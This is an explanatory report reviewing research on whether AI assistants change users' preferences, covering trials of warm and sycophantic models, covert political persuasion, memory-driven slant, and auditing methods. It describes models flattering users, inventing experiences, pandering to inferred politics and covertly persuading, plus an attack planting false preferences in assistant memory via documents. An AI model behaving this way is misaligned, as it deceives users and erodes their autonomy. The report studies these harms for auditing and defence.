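A smaller test gives better evidence that models often fail to infer how a user's preferences have changed. The researchers asked two newer models 200 questions about changed preferences, giving them only the relevant conversations instead of months of chat. GPT-6 Astra answered 27% correctly and Gemini 4 Argon 58%, no better than with the full history. When the researchers added one sentence in which the user stated her new preference, the scores rose by 22 and 11 points, respectively.

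Human annotators did well at a simpler version of the task. They saw the user's profile, her earlier preference and what she had said about the event, and picked her new preference from five possibilities. The majority choice was right for 86.7% of 60 questions. The annotators didn't have to read six months of conversation, so their score isn't directly comparable with the models' scores, but it shows that the events usually gave enough information to identify the new preference. On the 42 questions that all three annotators got right, Gemini 4 Argon scored 76% with the full history and GPT-6 Astra scored 33%.

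Taking notes made the newer models less accurate. When they had to summarize the relevant conversations and answer from their notes, Gemini's score fell from 58% to 42% and GPT-6 Astra's from 27% to 21.5%, even though their instructions were to record any preference that had changed. Condensing a person's history can remove details that show an old preference no longer holds. In Jain and colleagues' study, condensed profiles also produced the largest increases in sycophancy for three of the five models.

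To make the simulated users realistic, Li and colleagues also surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks. Participants described a new experience they were planning, rated six preferences it might affect, and rated them again two weeks later. Two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale after 17.5% of the 470 experiences that had happened or were under way, and by at least one point after about 70% of them.

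These figures don't show that the events caused the changes, because the calculation doesn't subtract how much people's ratings would have varied anyway. The participants were also unusual, since 87% worked in data annotation or AI training. But if large changes follow only about one event in six, an assistant that assumed its user had changed greatly after every new job or break-up would usually be wrong. It would also risk pushing her towards what it expected someone in her position to want. Such an event is a better reason to ask whether an old preference still holds than to replace it with a guess.

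## Have assistants been shown to change what people want?

Experiments on real people published in 2025 and 2026 show that assistants can sometimes change their users. People who talk to a warm or agreeable assistant for a few weeks become somewhat more inclined to turn to AI, and a biased assistant can shift people's political opinions. But most of these experiments varied the assistant's manner or instructions, not what it knew about the user, and the few that varied its memory found little effect.

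The experiments also measured different things. A belief is what someone takes to be true and an attitude is how favourably she regards something, but neither is a preference. Suppose Nadia talks to an assistant about trouble at work. She may come to believe that it never judges her and grow fond of it, but still prefer to ask her sister for advice. Changes in beliefs and attitudes often change preferences too, but researchers have to measure each one to know whether it changed.

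### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure someone gets from an experience, from wanting, the drive to seek it out or continue it. The two usually go together, but people can want something without liking it. Addiction is the extreme case, and a milder one is someone who keeps scrolling through a feed that bores her. An assistant that caused this would be hard to defend, because people would seek it out more while enjoying it less.

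*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) looked for this pattern in 2,028 British adults, who talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers used a steering vector to produce five versions of one model, Llama 3.1 70B, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. The warmer versions joked, simulated emotions, claimed experiences of their own and tried to build a relationship. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one version, to conversations about either personal matters or government policy, and to a model with or without memory of earlier conversations.

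After the first conversation, participants rated the two warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the two colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Ratings of the warmer versions fell by 0.17 points per conversation while ratings of the colder ones rose by 0.19, so slightly less than half of the change came from people growing tired of warmth.

Wanting, by contrast, increased. Each week, participants rated how sad they were that the week's conversations were over, which the researchers call separation distress. It averaged 6 points higher with the warmer versions, and it rose by about 2 points a week overall, faster with the warmer versions. This rise was driven by the last week, when participants were about to lose access to the AI, so some of it may be ordinary sadness about something ending.

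A better measure of preference is how likely participants thought they were to seek companionship from AI in future. Those who used the warmer versions scored 5.8 points higher than those who used the colder ones, after adjustment for their answers before the trial. In a parallel trial, 1,506 people had only one session, and a month later the model's warmth made no detectable difference to their answers. Moderate warmth had more effect than extreme warmth, and the researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was already more than halfway to that moderate level.

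Kirk and colleagues also let participants spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI. Overall, 44% did, but the warmer versions as a group didn't significantly raise this share. People were twice as likely to say goodbye after a month as after one session, though the researchers hadn't randomly assigned them to the longer or shorter trial.

The trial is good evidence that warmth increased the desire for AI companionship, but weaker evidence that this desire diverged from how much people liked the AI. Even at the end, participants found the warmer versions slightly more engaging, so they had reason to be sadder about losing them. Judging by changes in individual ratings, 23% of participants had come to want the AI more while liking it less. Fluctuations in ratings would also put some people in that group, so the randomized comparison is more informative. It showed about one additional person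 with this pattern for every 23 who used a warmer version instead of a colder one. Combining a warmer version with personal conversations raised this to about one additional person in every 11.

A month with the warmer versions had no detectable effect on participants' emotional or social health, but it changed their beliefs. They rated the AI 14 points closer to a friend on a scale from tool to friend, and were more inclined, by 5 points, to think that AI really is conscious. These beliefs may explain some of the new demand, since people have a reason to want the company of something they consider a friend. Where the model encouraged these beliefs by inventing experiences, that demand rests partly on deception.

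### An assistant that takes the user's side

The steering vector that made the model warmer also made it more sycophantic, so Kirk and colleagues' trial can't separate the effects of warmth from those of flattery. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, tested the effects of agreement more directly. They randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Participants with an AI had 12 conversations with it over three weeks about questionable personal decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The versions had the same instructions about tone, but the sycophantic one affirmed the user's views, while the neutral one offered several perspectives without taking sides.

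Each week, participants rated how inclined they were to seek personal advice from their AI and from close friends and family. The gap between the two ratings was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group ($d = 0.19$). This difference between the groups appeared early and lasted throughout the three weeks. It is a change in preference because it concerns where people would choose to go for advice.

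The sycophantic group was also less satisfied with its social interactions, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 ($d = 0.20$). An effect of this size means the average person in the sycophantic group was less satisfied than about 58% of the neutral group. But the sycophantic group didn't spend less time with other people, feel significantly less understood by them or become less willing to admit they might be wrong. The researchers had classed satisfaction as exploratory in advance, so that result needs replication more than the one about advice does.

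Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people became less satisfied because the AI had raised their standard of comparison. People in the neutral group felt 0.56 points more understood by other people than by the AI, compared with 0.13 points in the sycophantic group. This narrower gap statistically accounted for about two-fifths of the lower satisfaction, but the researchers didn't randomize how understood people felt, so they can't be sure it was the cause. A separate experiment with 592 people supports the idea. After one sycophantic conversation, people expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them ($d = 0.18$) and felt more strongly that they had already talked the problem through enough ($d = 0.26$).

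The sycophantic version had instructions to affirm participants whatever they said, so its agreement was poor evidence that it understood them. A person who seeks its advice because she took that agreement for understanding is relying on a mistake, even if she enjoys the conversations. This counts against the objection that participants simply learned that AI is good to talk to.

These effects occurred even though the software reset the chat history after every conversation. Participants still felt more understood by the AI as the weeks went on. In a separate sample of 500 people who tried all three versions, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one.

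### Choosing between AI and people

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, measured how a single conversation affects the choice between AI and people. In two experiments, participants recalled an emotional experience and chose whether to talk about it with an AI or a human stranger. Regardless of their choice, the researchers then randomly assigned them to text with one or the other for five minutes. Afterwards, 70.1% of the 529 people who had talked to an AI said they would choose AI next time, compared with 45.5% of the 415 who had talked to a stranger. The difference held whichever they had originally chosen.

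Shi and colleagues conclude that interacting with AI makes people more willing to choose it again, but most of the change in their experiments seems to have been towards people. About two-thirds of participants had chosen the AI beforehand. Talking to an AI left that share roughly unchanged, while talking to a stranger lowered it considerably. Participants found strangers much less judgemental than they had expected. The experiments therefore show that five minutes of conversation can change a preference.

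This is closer to what Elster called learning than to the fox's change of heart, because participants tried the thing and then revised their expectations of it. It also suggests that an assistant could lock in a preference without persuading anyone. If the assistant is always available, people who expect others to judge them may never have the conversations that would prove them wrong.

In a longer trial that researchers ran with OpenAI, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. Shi and colleagues report that participants' preferences shifted towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations turned personal. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so there was no comparison group to show how the same preferences would have developed without it.

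*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reported other results from the same trial earlier, so the two papers are not independent evidence. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use. Only emotional dependence comes close to a measure of what people want, because it includes the feeling of needing the chatbot.

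A published summary of Fang and colleagues' trial reports no main effects of condition, meaning that neither the voice nor the topic made an overall difference. The March 2025 version of the paper describes some small differences. For example, people who used either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who used text. But those differences come from an analysis that adjusts for how long people spent with the chatbot, which varied with the condition. People with the expressive voice spent about six minutes a day, and people with text spent about four. Adjusting for something the treatment changed can undo the benefit of randomization, so these differences are weak evidence.

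In the same paper, people who used the chatbot more each day ended the month lonelier and more dependent on it, even after adjusting for their scores at the start. But the researchers didn't assign people to heavier use, so loneliness that was growing for other reasons might have led some of them to use the chatbot more.

### What memory adds

These findings about warmth, agreement and voice concern an assistant's personality, so they don't show what personalization adds. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion paper on the OpenAI trial, suggests changes to the trial's design, including either requiring participants to personalize ChatGPT or forbidding them to.

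Kirk and colleagues randomized whether the model had memory. For half of the participants, it received summaries of their earlier conversations and instructions to use them. Participants in this half gave an average answer of 84 out of 100 when asked whether the AI seemed to remember them, compared with 33 in the other half. But memory made no detectable difference to how likeable, engaging or helpful participants found the AI, or to their emotional and social health.

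Memory did have small effects on beliefs. Participants whose model had memory rated it 3 points higher as a friend and rated AI 4.5 points higher on seeming conscious. These effects were about one-fifth and two-fifths as large as those of warmth. Memory may have added so little partly because warmth alone makes a model seem personalized. Among participants whose model had no memory, those with a warmer version rated it 13 points more personalized.

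Other evidence suggests that memory doesn't automatically make an assistant more appealing. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), annotators preferred answers that drew on memory in 38.7% of comparisons and answers without it in 41.9%. When the model was told to personalize aggressively, they preferred the answer without memory 49.3% of the time. Training on ratings like these would not obviously reward a model for using memory more.

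*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that was mainly about personalization. For five days, 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes a day talking to a model about their relationships. In the memory group, the model had summaries of the earlier conversations. In the survey group, it had a profile based on a long questionnaire about topics such as personality, hobbies and life events. In the control group, it had neither. The table compares the two personalized groups with the control group at the end of the trial.

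| Outcome | Memory | Survey profile |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling close to the AI | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Comfort asking an AI for advice | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Comfort asking a human expert for advice | No clear difference | Higher |
| Accepting impossible suggestions from the AI | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Thinking it acceptable for people to seek advice from chatbots | Lower | Lower |

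Closeness rose over the five days in all three groups, as did ratings of the AI's competence and usefulness. Using an assistant repeatedly therefore mattered more than whether it knew anything about the user. When personalization did make a difference, the effect was sometimes the opposite of the one usually feared. People in the control and memory groups became less comfortable asking other people for advice, but those in the survey group did not. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a model with survey data feels more like a machine, so people are less likely to treat it as a substitute for a friend. This explanation is a guess, but the result shows that different methods of personalization can have different effects.

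Some effects didn't depend on personal information. After the first conversation, both personalized groups were less inclined than the control group to follow the AI's advice ($d = -0.35$ for memory and $-0.41$ for the survey profile). But the memory group's model had no earlier conversations to draw on, so it differed from the control model only in its instructions to personalize. Those instructions may have made it seem presumptuous.

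The null results don't rule out modest effects. Akbulut and colleagues designed their trial to detect differences of about $d = 0.30$, so it could easily have missed an effect as small as the 0.19 that Ibrahim and colleagues found for sycophancy. Some exploratory analyses also suggest some influence. The number of personal details people disclosed grew faster in the memory group than in the control group, and the memory group later accepted somewhat more of the AI's plausible suggestions in a test ($d = 0.17$). The trial's model also had instructions not to speculate about its users, whereas ChatGPT's memory contains guesses about them.

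A larger gap is that almost all these outcomes concern the AI itself or where people go for advice. They don't measure whether memory makes someone's tastes, plans or politics more fixed over months of use.

### Hidden and open persuasion

Some experiments have measured changes in people's political opinions, not just in their relationship with AI, though they test a deliberate slant rather than ordinary personalization. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) had 2,582 people write about contested issues, some with an AI that suggested how to continue their sentences. The 1,485 people in the first experiment wrote about standardized tests in schools (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). Those who saw suggestions favouring the tests ended up nearly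 half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than those who wrote unaided.

Another group read the AI's arguments as a list, and their views shifted less, so the suggestions did more than supply arguments. Even the roughly 30% of users who accepted none of the suggestions shifted, although they may differ from the unaided group in other ways. Many participants may have had no settled view on standardized tests until they had to write about them, in which case they formed one while using the AI.

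In the second experiment, the researchers measured 1,097 people's opinions weeks before the task. They warned some participants before the task that the AI was biased, and told others afterwards. Telling them didn't reduce the shift in opinions in either case. This is a problem for the view that influence becomes acceptable once it is no longer hidden, since knowing about the bias didn't help people resist it. But the researchers measured only short-term effects, so the new opinions may not have lasted.

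Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested hidden persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary use. They built a chatbot with features like ChatGPT's and paid 3,160 registered American voters to use it. The first four weeks were without any persuasion. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups kept the ordinary chatbot, and at the end one of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that argued openly against each person's view.

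| | Hidden arguments over eight weeks | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitudes, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for paying everyone $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical number of words about basic income | 54 in each conversation that raised it | 212 |
| When the researchers measured the effect | At the end of the eight weeks | Straight after the conversation |

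The 1-point shift is too small to distinguish from zero, with a plausible range of −1.6 to 3.7 points. The attitude score, which combines three questions, gives some evidence of a small effect. The 21-point shift is much clearer, with a range of about 17 to 25 points.

One reason for the weak result is that the subject rarely came up. Although the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to the platform to create more openings, the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of people in the hidden-persuasion group never saw a mention. Rarity doesn't fully explain the result, though. Velez and colleagues estimate that the effect on people who did receive the message was only 0.068 standard deviations, and people with more openings for the subject weren't more persuaded.

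The contrast between 1 point and 21 therefore doesn't cleanly measure how much hiding persuasion weakens it, because the open conversation was also longer, kept people's attention on the subject and came just before the final questions. The autocomplete suggestions influenced people who mostly didn't notice the bias, but everyone in that experiment was already writing about the issue. Velez and colleagues found something similar when they paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that was instructed to present social media favourably to some of them. Attitudes moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later. Hidden persuasion seems to work better when people are already thinking about the subject.

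Some users noticed the arguments about basic income. The hidden-persuasion group rated the chatbot 0.13 points higher on a five-point scale for trying to persuade them, and was slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend. But the group trusted the chatbot as much as the control group did and sent about as many messages. Covert persuasion would therefore hurt a company's business somewhat, though these users showed no sign of leaving during the trial.

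Which side the chatbot argued depended on each person's earlier opinion, which is a limited kind of personalization. But everyone in the hidden-persuasion group got arguments against their own view, so the experiment doesn't show whether tailoring made the arguments more effective or what happens when an assistant reinforces what someone already thinks.

The eight-week result is reassuring about a company slipping a single political message into everyday conversations, but less so about subjects that people regularly raise themselves. Someone who hardly ever discusses basic income with an assistant may ask it what to cook or buy several times a week, and each request gives it a chance to influence their choice. Users also encounter the assistant's manner in every conversation, which may help explain why a few weeks of warmth or agreement changed how willing people were to turn to AI.

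## How can shaping be detected in a working assistant?

Kirk, Ibrahim and their colleagues could measure changes in people's preferences because they controlled the assistants and randomly assigned people to different versions. An auditor of a product already in use often has only a record of what the assistant offered and what users accepted. That record can show that the assistant suits its users better than it used to, but not whether it learned their preferences or changed them.

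### Did the assistant learn, or did the user change?

Suppose an assistant recommends novels to Priya, and we score novels from 0 (slow and literary) to 10 (fast thrillers). In January she would most enjoy a 3. The assistant knows nothing about her, so it suggests books around 7, and she accepts one in five. By June she accepts four in five. The assistant may have learned to suggest 3s, Priya may have come to like 7s, or both may have shifted to about 5.

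The list of suggestions narrows this down a little. If the assistant still suggests 7s and she now accepts them, it hasn't learned her original taste. But her taste may not have changed either, because people sometimes take what they are offered after they stop expecting anything better. What she accepts also depends on the list, which the assistant controls.

Carroll and colleagues, in their 2022 study of recommender systems, treat preferences as something nobody can observe directly. To infer them from choices, an analyst has to assume a choice model, a rule connecting what people value to what they pick. In theirs, the probability that someone picks an item $x$ is proportional to

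$$(\text{share of } x \text{ in the list}) \times e^{\beta v(x)}$$

where $v(x)$ is how much she values the item and $\beta$ is how reliably she acts on her values. If three-quarters of the list are thrillers and Priya picks a thriller three-quarters of the time, the model implies that she has no preference at all. If she picks thrillers that often from a list that is half thrillers, the odds of 3 to 1 imply that she values them more, by $\ln 3 / \beta$, or about $1.1/\beta$.

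More data wouldn't remove the ambiguity that Alice's Friday burgers illustrated, because $\beta$ and $v$ appear only as a product. If an assistant made Priya more decisive without changing her preferences, an analyst who assumed $\beta$ had stayed the same would report that her preferences had grown stronger.

### An experiment with three groups

Random assignment avoids much of this difficulty. Imagine that researchers recruit several thousand people who are willing to use an assistant or go without one for a year. They assign each person to an assistant with memory, the same assistant without memory, or no assistant. At the start and end, everyone answers a questionnaire, outside the assistant, about how strongly they prefer familiar holiday destinations to new ones. The results, on a scale from 0 to 10, might look like this:

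| Group | Start | End | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 5.0 | 5.4 | +0.4 |
| Assistant, memory off | 5.0 | 5.7 | +0.7 |
| Assistant, memory on | 5.0 | 6.3 | +1.3 |

The change of 0.4 points in the group with no assistant is background drift, perhaps because air fares rose or participants were a year older. The group whose assistant had no memory changed by 0.7 points, so the assistant's general effect is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. The group whose assistant had memory changed by 1.3 points, so the effect of personalization through memory is 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6.

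A company that surveyed only its memory users would find a change of 1.3 points and wrongly attribute the background drift to its product. If it compared users with memory on and off, it would correctly find memory's 0.6-point effect but miss the 0.3 points by which the assistant moves all its users. The group without an assistant also helps detect lock-in. If memory users had stayed at 5.0 all year, a before-and-after survey would show no change, but comparing them with that group would show that the assistant had kept them 0.4 points below where they would otherwise have been.

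Averages can hide reinforcement. Suppose half the memory users start at 3 and end at 2, while the other half start at 7 and end at 8. The average stays at 5, but everyone has become more extreme. Researchers therefore also need to measure how far people move in the direction they already leaned, and compare that movement across the groups, because extreme answers tend to be milder when people are asked again, even without the assistant's influence.

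Such an experiment is hard to run. People in the group without an assistant may use one anyway, which would make the measured effects too small. If people whose assistant has no memory get frustrated and quit, those who remain will no longer be comparable with the other groups, so researchers have to follow up the people who quit too. Detecting small effects also requires large groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups, researchers need about 400 people in each, and for 0.1 they need about 1,600. Using life without an assistant as the baseline is also partly a value judgement.

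### Asking the same question with memory on and off

Testing whether memory changes the answers is much quicker, since an auditor can ask one person's assistant the same question with memory on and off. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton's Algorithms+Elections Project, reports such an audit from the last days before the American midterm elections. The researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension sent political questions through each person's account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The questions covered the candidates' positions, the administration's record, local election news and whom to vote for.

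Two language models from different companies rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side), without knowing which answers had used memory. ChatGPT rarely answers a question the same way twice, so the researchers measured the average gap between answers with and without memory, then subtracted the gap between repeated answers in the same setting. For example, if the answers with memory scored +2 and +1 and those without scored 0 and −1, the four gaps between settings would average 2. The gap within each setting would be 1, so the effect of memory would be 1 point.

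The real effect was 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly a tenth of a point. Answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations on average. ChatGPT made outright recommendations in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both with memory on. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasized. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Tameez, 2026) quotes the project's finding that answers with memory were also 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often.

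Two of the published examples suggest that a move "towards the user's side" can make an answer either more one-sided or more balanced. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got a balanced answer without memory, rated 0, and a one-sided answer with it, rated −3. A Republican in Ohio who cared most about drug prices got an answer rated −1.5 without memory and a more balanced one, rated 0, with it.

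This is unusually direct evidence about a commercial product, because the memories came from people's own use and each person served as their own comparison. The analysis is preliminary, and the researchers expect the numbers to change. Turning memory off also doesn't remove all personalization. The Algorithms+Elections Project notes that a model can often still see a user's full name and approximate location.

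The audit measured the assistant's answers but didn't measure the views of the people who read them. It also took each person's party at the time as given. If months of conversation with the assistant had already made someone more Republican, the audit would record answers slanted to suit a Republican but couldn't show that the assistant had helped make them one.

### Synthetic users

Auditors can also have language models play the users. In *AI Pandering* (2026), language models took on political personas and talked to ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety without stating their ideology. The paper reports consistent evidence that the chatbots pandered to the political views they inferred. But invented personas may exaggerate such effects. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) warn that a model's inferences about its user often follow stereotypes, and a persona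 built from a few political traits gives the model little other information.

Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, explain what synthetic users add. If a platform shows older people different content, it may be responding to their age or to what they click, and in real people the two go together. The researchers therefore gave several accounts the same persona, and so the same way of behaving, but varied one thing the platform could see. If $\pi$ is the persona's way of behaving and $Y$ is an outcome such as the share of political posts, the effect of changing the signal from $s_0$ to $s_1$ is

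$$\Delta_\pi(s_1, s_0) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid s_1, \pi] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid s_0, \pi]$$

They ran 1,120 such accounts on the social network X for 24 days after the 2024 presidential election, with 14 personas and variations in age, gender and location. Changing these signals made little difference on average across all personas. For individual personas, about twice as many effects were statistically significant as chance would produce, and they went in different directions. An assistant audit that reported only the average could likewise miss that memory affects some kinds of people and not others.

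A synthetic user with a fixed persona can't show whether real users change, but it is useful for the other half of Priya's problem. If an assistant's suggestions increasingly suit a user whose tastes never change, the assistant must have learned. Auditors could compare that improvement with the improvement for real people who started with similar tastes. A larger improvement for the real people would be a reason to look for changes in what they want, though not proof, since real people also choose differently from synthetic users.

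### Predicting a shift before release

Ideally, a company would learn how a new system will change users' preferences before releasing it. Carroll and colleagues propose to do this with a learned user model, a neural network that predicts how people's preferences develop. From the lists that past users saw and the items they chose, the network estimates their current preferences, then predicts their next choice using an assumed model of how preferences lead to choices. Developers train the network by comparing its predictions with what users actually chose. They can then run a new recommender on users simulated by the network and track how their preferences change.

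The researchers tested the method on 10,000 short histories from simulated users whose true preferences they knew. They scored each recommender's results against three sets of preferences: those users had at the time, those they started with, and those they would have developed with random recommendations. The first two recommenders in the table aim only for engagement, while the third also gets credit for results that satisfy the last two sets of preferences.

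| What the recommender aims at | Preferences at the time | Starting preferences | Preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next choice | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run engagement and the other two standards | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The second recommender would rank first on engagement, but its recommendations had about zero value when judged by the preferences its users started with. The third had somewhat lower engagement but did far better by the other standards.

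Those scores use the artificial users' true preferences. The learned model's estimates also ranked the third recommender above the second, but they understated the difference. The second recommender's three scores add up to 6.33, while the model estimated 8.91. The third's add up to 16.05, while the model estimated 14.87. A company relying on such a model might choose the better system but underestimate how much harm the worse one would do.

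Nobody knows how well this method would work on real people. Carroll and colleagues set up the simulation so that a long-run recommender would benefit from changing its users, and they had to specify the choice model. The method worked nearly as well when that model was somewhat wrong. But real preferences also change because of beliefs, friends and events that never appear in a click history. An assistant would be harder to model than a recommender because it produces new text instead of choosing from a fixed list.

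### What conversation logs reveal

Developers can also study the conversations themselves. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Other Claude models classified the conversations so that the researchers could look for patterns without reading them. The researchers looked for three kinds of "disempowerment potential", meaning a risk that the user would form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values.

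The most common kind of severe case, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe cases of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development. The classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so the boundary between "mild" and "moderate" is rough.

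These figures concern the risk of harm. A user who asks Claude whether her partner is a bad person, and gets a confident yes, may already have thought so. To find cases where harm had happened, the researchers looked for signs in the conversation, such as expressions of regret or actions based on a false belief. They found signs of false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of actions against the user's values in 0.018%. For example, some users sent a message Claude had drafted and then told it the words didn't sound like them.

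Sharma and colleagues found no cases in which a user had made value judgements that weren't their own. They caution that they may have missed some, since the method only detects people who recognize the harm and say so in the same conversation. Someone whose values had changed completely would not regret the change, so the method is least likely to detect the most complete changes. It also examined each conversation separately, with no record of what the person had valued a year earlier.

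The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. So did conversations in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average when there were signs, often including regret, that people had acted or judged against their own values. Ratings therefore seem useful for detecting harm that users notice, but not harm that they don't, which may even raise ratings.

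Among the rated conversations, moderate and severe risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. A shift towards more personal topics doesn't fully explain the rise, because these risks also became more common within those topics. But the people who leave ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Researchers can't tell from the logs whether the rise came from these changes or from a change in the assistant. The logs are more useful for choosing which kinds of conversation to study in a randomized trial.

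### Did the user write the new preference?

An assistant's memory of a user can change when the user's preferences haven't. Suppose an assistant has recorded that an engineer likes detailed technical explanations, and it later adds that she wants short summaries with no code. Her preference may have changed because she became a manager. But she may have wanted brevity only for one meeting, or been sarcastic about a long answer. An attacker may also have hidden the request in a document that the assistant read. An auditor who counted every new entry as a changed preference would overstate how much users change.

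Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026), in *CAPTURE*, built a system to tell these cases apart. They first prove a limit on simple rules that look only at where a statement came from and how long ago something last confirmed the old preference. If $F$ is the share of planted statements that a rule accepts and $R$ is the share of genuine changes that it rejects, then against the best attacker

$$F + R \ge 1 - \delta$$

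Here $\delta$ measures how different planted and genuine statements still look on those two features. It is 0 if they look identical and 1 if they never overlap. If $\delta$ is 0.3, a rule that accepts only 10% of planted statements must reject at least 60% of genuine changes. Asking the user can do better than this limit because the answer provides new information, as long as the question isn't too annoying and the answer is usually right.

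CAPTURE uses the full conversation history and asks the user when it is uncertain, which happened in 7.8% of turns. The table compares it with two simpler approaches on 480 synthetic test conversations.

| Method | Planted preferences that affected replies | Genuine changes followed |
|---|---|---|
| Favour recent statements | 51.6% | 85.7% |
| Trust only what comes from the user | 20.0% | 74.1% |
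| CAPTURE | 11.5% | 83.5% |

A rule that trusts only the user fails badly when she pastes in text an attacker wrote, because the words then seem to be hers. CAPTURE's advantage is smaller when attackers adapt to it. Their success rate rose to 24.7%, and the difference from the user-only rule (22.1%) could have been due to chance. Hossain and colleagues also replayed the histories of 40 people who had used an assistant for two to three weeks, and CAPTURE still did better than a simpler memory system. But the researchers had planted the attacks themselves, and whenever CAPTURE asked a question, it received a stored correct answer instead of the person's own.

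CAPTURE can improve the data an auditor starts with, but it doesn't address shaping. If Alice's assistant soothes her until she no longer wants to eat well, she will eventually tell it so in her own words, over several conversations. Even a perfect version of CAPTURE would accept her statement as genuine, because it checks only who wrote the preference, not what caused it.

### Asking people later

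Auditors can also survey users, ideally outside the assistant and some time after the conversations. The delay gives users time to find out how the advice turned out. If auditors also ask some users to stop using the assistant for a month before the final survey, they can see which changes last without it. Taking a survey can itself make people form a preference, so some participants should take only the final one, and auditors can compare their answers with those of people who also took an earlier one.

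A delayed survey won't help if a user's false belief lasts, though. In Sharma and colleagues' data, most users who had adopted false beliefs still held them when the conversation ended, and many would presumably rate the assistant just as highly a month later. Some users also drop out before a delayed survey, and those who stopped using an assistant because they disliked its influence may be the least likely to reply.

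If someone says she is happy with her new preference, the assistant's influence may have produced that approval. Researchers can learn more by asking how the change came about, and by also asking people before it happens. At the start of the holiday trial, they could ask people whether they would mind becoming less adventurous and which kinds of influence they would accept. At the end, they could show each person those answers along with a plain account of what the assistant had recommended and left out. If a person accepts the change both times, that is much better evidence of legitimate personalization than a thumbs-up.

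People may not find it intrusive when an assistant asks whether an old preference still holds. In *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, Dey, Das and colleagues (2026) had annotators choose between replies in 500 conversations. When it was unclear whether an old preference still held, the annotators favoured a reply that asked, checked or kept several options open 82% of the time, and one that acted on the old preference only 8.5% of the time. Eight language models mainly acted on the old preference in 59% of their replies. Acting on old preferences also makes shaping harder for auditors to detect, because a user who keeps getting what she used to like, and accepts it, will appear not to have changed.

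Even a flawless trial wouldn't settle whether the influence was legitimate because, as with Bob and Diana, cases that deserve different verdicts can produce the same numbers. Suppose two assistants each raise people's liking for familiar holidays by 0.6 points. One reminds its users, accurately, that they had complained about most of their trips to new places. The other stops mentioning new places. The trial would show the same effect for both, and the second group might be just as content. To tell the assistants apart, an auditor would have to read the conversations and work out what else each one could have suggested. The auditor would still have to judge whether the omission was wrong, which depends partly on whether the user had asked for a short list of places she was sure to like.

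## What do developers and laws require, and what can design do?

An auditor needs a standard for deciding whether an assistant was wrong to leave something out. Developers have published standards for their own models, and European law adds others. Most of these standards concern how an assistant influences people and contain little about what people come to want as a result.

### Three developers' rules

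OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized it around five values, which it introduced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Two of them bear directly on influence. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), faithfulness to human intent means understanding what matters to people and helping them pursue it, and human agency means strengthening their ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

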